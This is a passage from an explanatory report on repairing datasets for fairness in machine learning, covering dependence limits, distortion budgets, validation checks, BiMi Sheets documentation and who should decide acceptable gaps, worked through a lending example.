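Where a clear legal standard exists, Calmon and colleagues recommend translating it into the limit. Otherwise, they recommend consulting domain experts and stakeholders. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts typically require a ratio of at least 80% between groups or allow a difference of up to 10 percentage points. These rules can give different results when positive outcomes are rare. If a lender approves 12% of one group and 4% of another, the 8-point difference is within the limit, but the 33% ratio is too low. A team should therefore calculate both the difference and the ratio before choosing a rule.

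Giddens and colleagues instead advise taking the smallest dependence limit, ε, that still has a solution, so the distortion budgets determine the limit. A team can combine the two approaches by fixing the largest acceptable ε in advance and then trying smaller values when it compares settings. If the data are synthetic records generated under differential privacy, trying more values causes no additional privacy loss, because the repair never uses the original records.

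### When no repair fits the limits

Suppose the 200 people in the running example are a lender's past borrowers, and auditors have confirmed half of each kind of label in each group. The lender freezes the confirmed labels and allows each of the others a 25% chance of flipping. The best repair then leaves about 52 positive labels in group a and 39 in group b, a ratio of 0.74. The lender wanted a ratio of at least 0.8 to meet the 80% rule (a pairwise ε of 0.25), so the program has no solution. The lender has four options.

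| Response | New setting | Ratio in the labels | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the dependence limit | ε = 0.36 | 0.74 | The labels miss the 80% rule |
| Widen the budget for unconfirmed labels | c = 0.31 | 0.80 | Each unconfirmed label has a higher chance of changing |
| Unfreeze 22 of the 100 confirmed labels | c stays at 0.25 | 0.80 | About 4 confirmed outcomes become false |
| Abandon the repair | None | 0.50 | The lender has to address the gap in another way |

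Widening a budget can work well, as when Calmon and colleagues doubled theirs on COMPAS. The lender should say which budget it is widening and ask whoever approved the old figure to approve the new one. Widening every budget a little would be easier but would also permit changes unrelated to the problem.

The best option depends on what the labels record. If the unconfirmed labels are loan officers' opinions, the wider budget is easy to defend, because those opinions may be biased. If they are repayment records that auditors have not checked yet, most are probably accurate, and the lender should consider abandoning the repair. It could instead reweigh the records, adjust a model's outputs or collect better labels. Unfreezing a variable makes sense only if somebody froze it without a strong reason.

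Sohn and colleagues' method never ends with a finding that no solution exists, because it penalises dependence without setting a limit on it. The team sees the same conflict when no setting brings the gap low enough, and then has the same four options.

### Comparing the settings

Sohn and colleagues recommend keeping the fairness weight, λF, fairly high in their method and varying the feature budget, δX. They considered λF values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and their main trade-off plots use 10. A low λF puts little pressure on the networks to use up the budget, so changing δX might barely affect the results.

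They suggest trying a label budget, δY, above zero only if adjusting λF and δX doesn't give a satisfactory trade-off, or if the original labels are hard to predict. So they changed labels only in ACSPublicCoverage, the hardest of their three datasets to predict. A team that changes labels should still measure accuracy against the original ones.

Each new setting requires retraining the networks, and Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs relatively heavy computation and depends on specialised processors (GPUs). Testing every combination of four λF values and three δX values, with five runs each, would take 60 training runs. Holding λF fixed would cut this to 15.

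For the 2017 program, the settings to vary are ε and the distortion budgets. In Giddens and colleagues' tests on Adult, larger budgets generally brought a trained classifier's predictions closer to parity, especially at the stricter ε of 0.025. The dependence limit applied to the labels in every case, so checking only that limit would not have revealed the improvement.

### Choosing one setting and confirming it

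A team should write down a rule for what counts as acceptable before it sees the results, because afterwards it can justify whichever setting it likes. One possible rule is the largest δX at which no model's AUC falls by more than 0.03. On ACSPublicCoverage with the labels unchanged, δX = 0.05 lowers the random forest's AUC by 0.021 but the neural network's by 0.051, so the rule selects δX = 0.01. A team that tested only the random forest would have chosen 0.05, and users with neural networks would have lost more AUC than the rule allows. Hypervolume cannot replace such a rule because it scores a method's settings as a set and does not pick one.

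Another rule is to take the smallest budget that reaches a required ratio. In the smile experiment, the rule would give δX = 0.010 for a required ratio of 0.8, and the average ratio at that budget was 0.84. However, the predicted rates varied between runs. If the rates for men and women varied independently, nearly one run in four would fall below 0.8, so the team has to check the particular repair it plans to release.

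The winning setting also tends to look better than it is. If 12 settings are equally good and each measured AUC has an independent error of about 0.01, the highest measured AUC will be too high by about 0.016 on average. The last check therefore needs records that were not used to compute the repair or choose the settings.

Those records must include enough people from each group. With 1,000 people per group and selection rates near 45%, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 4 percentage points. With 100 per group, it is about 14 points, so the true gap could be 10 points even if the measured gap is zero.

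The team should train several types of model on the repaired data, then check each group's selection and error rates on the untouched records. It should also look for unusually large changes to individual records, which an average budget can hide. If the repair fails, the team needs fresh records to test its second choice, because reusing the same ones would make them part of the selection.

### Recording the decisions

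In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) propose a standard information sheet for methods that reduce bias. They first checked the online documentation of 20 such methods in five toolkits and found no consistency in what it covered. They could not find which types of dataset the AIF360 version of the 2017 program accepts, which combinations of sensitive attributes it can handle or whether it guarantees fairness.

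Each sheet has six sections. The fairness section has three options for the level of guarantee a method offers: a guarantee that a fairness limit holds, a setting for the strength of the intervention, or neither. Sohn and colleagues' method would belong in the second category because λF is such a setting. Defrance and colleagues have published 24 finished sheets, including one for the 2017 program, which the table summarises.

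| Section | Entry for Calmon and colleagues' program |
|---|---|
| Metadata | "Optimized Preprocessing" in AIF360, version 0.6.1, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Method description | Random changes to features and labels, with limits on group differences and individual distortion |
| Pipeline architecture | Pre-processing, for use with any later model; original tests used logistic regression and random forests |
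| Fairness type | Categorical sensitive attributes; demographic parity, guaranteed for the dataset but not for a model's predictions |
| Implementation constraints | Python and scikit-learn; the user supplies the tunable settings |
| Tested use cases | Adult, COMPAS and German credit |

The fairness entry is especially useful because someone who read only "fairness guaranteed" might think the guarantee covers a model's decisions. But the sheets can contain mistakes. The quantile repair sheet lists the method as changing labels, when it changes features. Users should therefore check a sheet against the original paper.

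A BiMi Sheet describes a method, not one organisation's use of it, so a team needs a separate record of who set the budgets and why. If the lender in the example chose the wider budget, its record might look like this.

| Item | Setting | Who decided, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed repayment labels | Frozen | Head of audit, because auditors had verified them |
| Unconfirmed labels | At most a 31% chance of a flip | Credit committee, after 25% left no solution |
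| Income and other features | Frozen | Data manager, because other departments use the same records |
| Dependence limit | Pairwise ε of 0.25 | Credit committee, after consulting borrowers |
| Rule for the final check | Ratio of at least 0.8 for every model tested | Credit committee, before seeing any results |

### How organisations choose in practice

Researchers know very little about how organisations set distortion budgets. The best-documented budgets are those researchers chose for their own experiments, and interviews with practitioners mostly cover fairness work in general.

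Interviews in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) suggest that many teams have not reached the point of choosing a budget. Many of the people interviewed had no formal technique for promoting fairness, and one reported relying on "just data observation". Others worked on their training data, often as a first step. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that practitioners often prefer ordinary steps, such as rescaling or resampling data, to methods designed specifically to reduce bias.

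The evidence from public code is slightly different. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects that use fairness tools. Of these, 37.9% used pre-processing and 44.8% changed the training, although the paper also describes pre-processing as the dominant approach over the years. One project, with a police use case, used reweighing, which has no budget to set. Public projects may be only exercises or demonstrations, so these figures do not show how many organisations make decisions with repaired data.

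The tools may be part of the problem. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 large companies and surveyed another 267. They warned that fairness tools often seemed to be designed more around the available algorithms than around what teams needed. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) observed 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Defrance and colleagues cite its finding that better guidance would encourage adoption. Practitioners need more guidance than usual to use a method that requires a penalty for every possible change.

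Technical standards are another place to look for guidance. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers the treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression.

### Experts or the people affected?

Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to make fairness decisions usually left to experts. Each used a prototype based on the German credit dataset to choose which features to protect, how to measure fairness for each one and how large a gap to accept. They wanted to protect far more features than discrimination law covers, and chose different measures for different features. The gaps they accepted varied, but were smaller than experts usually allow.

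This is a good reason not to treat the 80% rule as a measure of what the public would accept. But the participants did not have to decide how far a lender may alter records to meet their limits. In the running example with no frozen labels, moving from the 80% rule to full parity takes about ten more label changes. Some people who want parity might accept those changes, while others might prefer a larger gap and more accurate records.

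*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), a study of recruitment in two organisations, found that people who agreed a fairness problem existed did not necessarily accept the proposed remedy. Likewise, people who agree that a dataset is unfair have not thereby agreed to its repair, so a team should ask about the fairness gap and the changes to the data together.

Experts can better judge what a change would do to the data. A clinician can say whether a small change in blood pressure matters for treatment, and a credit analyst can say whether a 15-point change in a score would affect a loan. But this knowledge does not make them authorities on how much inequality is acceptable, and they may not know which errors in a record would trouble the person it describes. Applicants and borrowers can give their views on both questions, but they disagree with each other, and a small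 panel may not represent everyone affected.

It makes sense for experts to set the scale of changes and identify which measurements must stay accurate, and for the people affected to help set the dependence limit and propose changes to forbid. The organisation still has to settle disagreements, so a named person should make the final decision and record any objections.
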